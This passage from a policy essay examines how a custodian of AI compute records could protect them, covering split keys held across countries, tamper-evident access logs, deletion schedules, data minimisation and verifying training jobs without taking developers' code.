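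If three holders rebuilt the key on one machine, whoever controlled that machine could copy the key and read everything from then on. To prevent this, a custodian would need a method such as threshold decryption, in which each holder's computer does part of the calculation on one approved record and nobody ever assembles the key. Giving each developer's records a new key every month would also limit the damage if a key leaked.

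If each holder has an independent 10% chance of giving in to an improper request, the chance that at least three of the five give in is about 0.9%. The arrangement is also fairly reliable in daily use. If each holder is unreachable 5% of the time, fewer than three are available only about 0.1% of the time. Requiring all five would lock the custodian out 23% of the time.

These numbers again hold only if the holders are independent. Suppose three holders are in the United States, one in Germany and one in Japan. A single American court could order the three to open a record and forbid them to tell anyone, so the other two would never hear of it. If there is a 10% chance that the court grants an improper order, there is at least a 10% chance that the records are improperly opened, however honest the holders are. The US government could also halt every audit that needed the encrypted fields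 by forbidding its three holders to take part, because the other two could not open anything on their own. Moving one of the American shares to Brazil solves both problems because no country then has more than two holders, although allied governments might still act together.

Both the key shares and the people who hold them have to be abroad. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, protects the master key of the domain name system in a similar way. At least three of seven outside volunteers must attend to unlock the hardware that stores the key. The volunteers come from several countries, but ICANN has kept the hardware and their smartcards at two sites, both in the United States. A German holder who stored a share with an American cloud company would have a comparable problem, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 US authorities can compel American providers to produce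 data they control, wherever they store it.

Split keys offer little protection against industry capture. They do not correct false entries, and a developer that persuaded three holders to refuse could block an audit. Reviewers who check 750 jobs a month also cannot wait for three approvals per job, so the holders could approve the month's random sample as a single list and consider agency requests one by one. Split keys do not prevent a reviewer from copying a record after opening it.

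### Logging access, deleting records and collecting less

An access log is useful only if the people it embarrasses cannot edit it. The custodian can give each entry a fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, and an outsider who saved last month's final fingerprint will see that it no longer matches. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already record them in similar public logs, and the main browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs.

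Key holders could refuse to decrypt a record until the request appears in a public log. Secret access would then require three holders to break this rule. The public entry might give only the date, the type of requester, the legal basis and the number of records, with the other details encrypted for an overseer.

Such a log makes work harder for investigators and auditors. A thief who sees a burst of requests a week after stealing a model learns that someone is investigating. A developer that can see which jobs reviewers opened gradually learns what makes them suspicious, and can design its next false label to avoid it. Publishing entries in batches after a few months would reduce both problems, but any alarm would come later.

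Deletion dates limit how much an intruder can take. A custodian that receives three million entries a year holds at most six million if it deletes them after two years, but 30 million if it keeps them for ten. Threshold keys also make deletion more credible. If each month's records have their own key, three of the five holders can permanently end access to that month by destroying their shares, because the remaining two shares are not enough to decrypt it. An agency that had copied the encrypted files but not yet opened them could then no longer read them.

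But if an auditor discovers after 30 months that a reviewer favoured a future employer, the records of the first six months of that reviewer's work are already gone. Developers would also have a reason to drag out a dispute until the records disappeared. The deletion clock should therefore stop for the disputed entries as soon as anyone raises a formal objection.

Collecting less is the most dependable protection, because nobody can steal or subpoena what the custodian never had. EU data protection law applies this principle to personal data and calls it data minimisation. But some seemingly harmless cuts can ruin an audit. Suppose a custodian accepts chip-hours rounded to the nearest 10,000, to hide the exact size of experiments. The sample job of 96,000 chip-hours becomes 100,000, which is close enough. But if the developer splits it into 20 jobs of 4,800 chip-hours, each rounds to zero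 and the job disappears from the total. The custodian should collect exact hours and round the figures it releases.

Replacing users' names with pseudonyms hardly hinders an auditor, but leaving out the code and datasets makes it impossible to check whether a label is accurate. Many people therefore hope for tools that could check labels without giving the custodian the code.

### Checking a job without taking the code

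*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such a tool might work. Monitoring devices tap the data centre's network. The developer keeps the readable evidence of what ran on the chips, and the custodian receives only commitments, which are digital fingerprints that would expose later changes to the evidence without revealing its contents. Later the custodian picks some of the evidence at random, and the developer loads it into a secure evaluation environment, a machine that outputs only a result in a format both sides have agreed on. Repeated calculation, cross-checks and physical monitoring are meant to catch cheating by either side.

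This would address a weakness of ordinary file fingerprints, which cannot show that the logged file was the one that ran. The evaluation environment could rerun part of the job and compare the outcome with the recorded traffic. If the agreed result were only a category and a number of chip-hours, an agency that broke into the custodian would find no code or datasets.

The custodian would need to rerun only a small sample of a developer's work. A random sample of 300 segments of 1,000 chip-hours each would cost $600,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and would have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment if 1% of them were false. By comparison, rerunning 1% of the work of a developer with a million H100-equivalents would occupy 10,000 chips all year and cost about $175 million, three and a half times the custodian's budget.

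Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the repeated work. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything else about it. These proofs are not yet practical for AI work on this scale, so the design leaves them for later, "if and when they become viable".

The field is growing from a small base. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya describes a workshop of about 40 people that the Future of Life Institute initiated to plan verification tools for AI treaties, and writes that efforts to build the field were only beginning. Scher (2025) roughly estimated the feasibility and development time of a range of methods, but called the research nascent. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could produce trustworthy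 evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. They covered recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs, sensors and confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data while a chip processes it. Attendance is a poor measure of progress, and the December survey mentioned earlier found the tools unready for deployment.

Even if the tools worked, somebody would still have to write the test that decides whether a job was capabilities work. The evaluation environment can confirm that the job trained a certain model on certain data, but not how to classify it. Developers would lobby over the test as they might now lobby over individual labels, but they would at least have to do so openly and before they knew which jobs the custodian would choose.

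A custodian that started in 2027 would have to send reviewers to read code on developers' machines. But it could ask for commitments from the first day, because they reveal almost nothing and the design allows challenges long after a job has ended. If the law made developers keep the underlying evidence for five years, a reviewer with better tools in 2030 could still expose a false entry from 2027, and developers would have to consider that when making entries.
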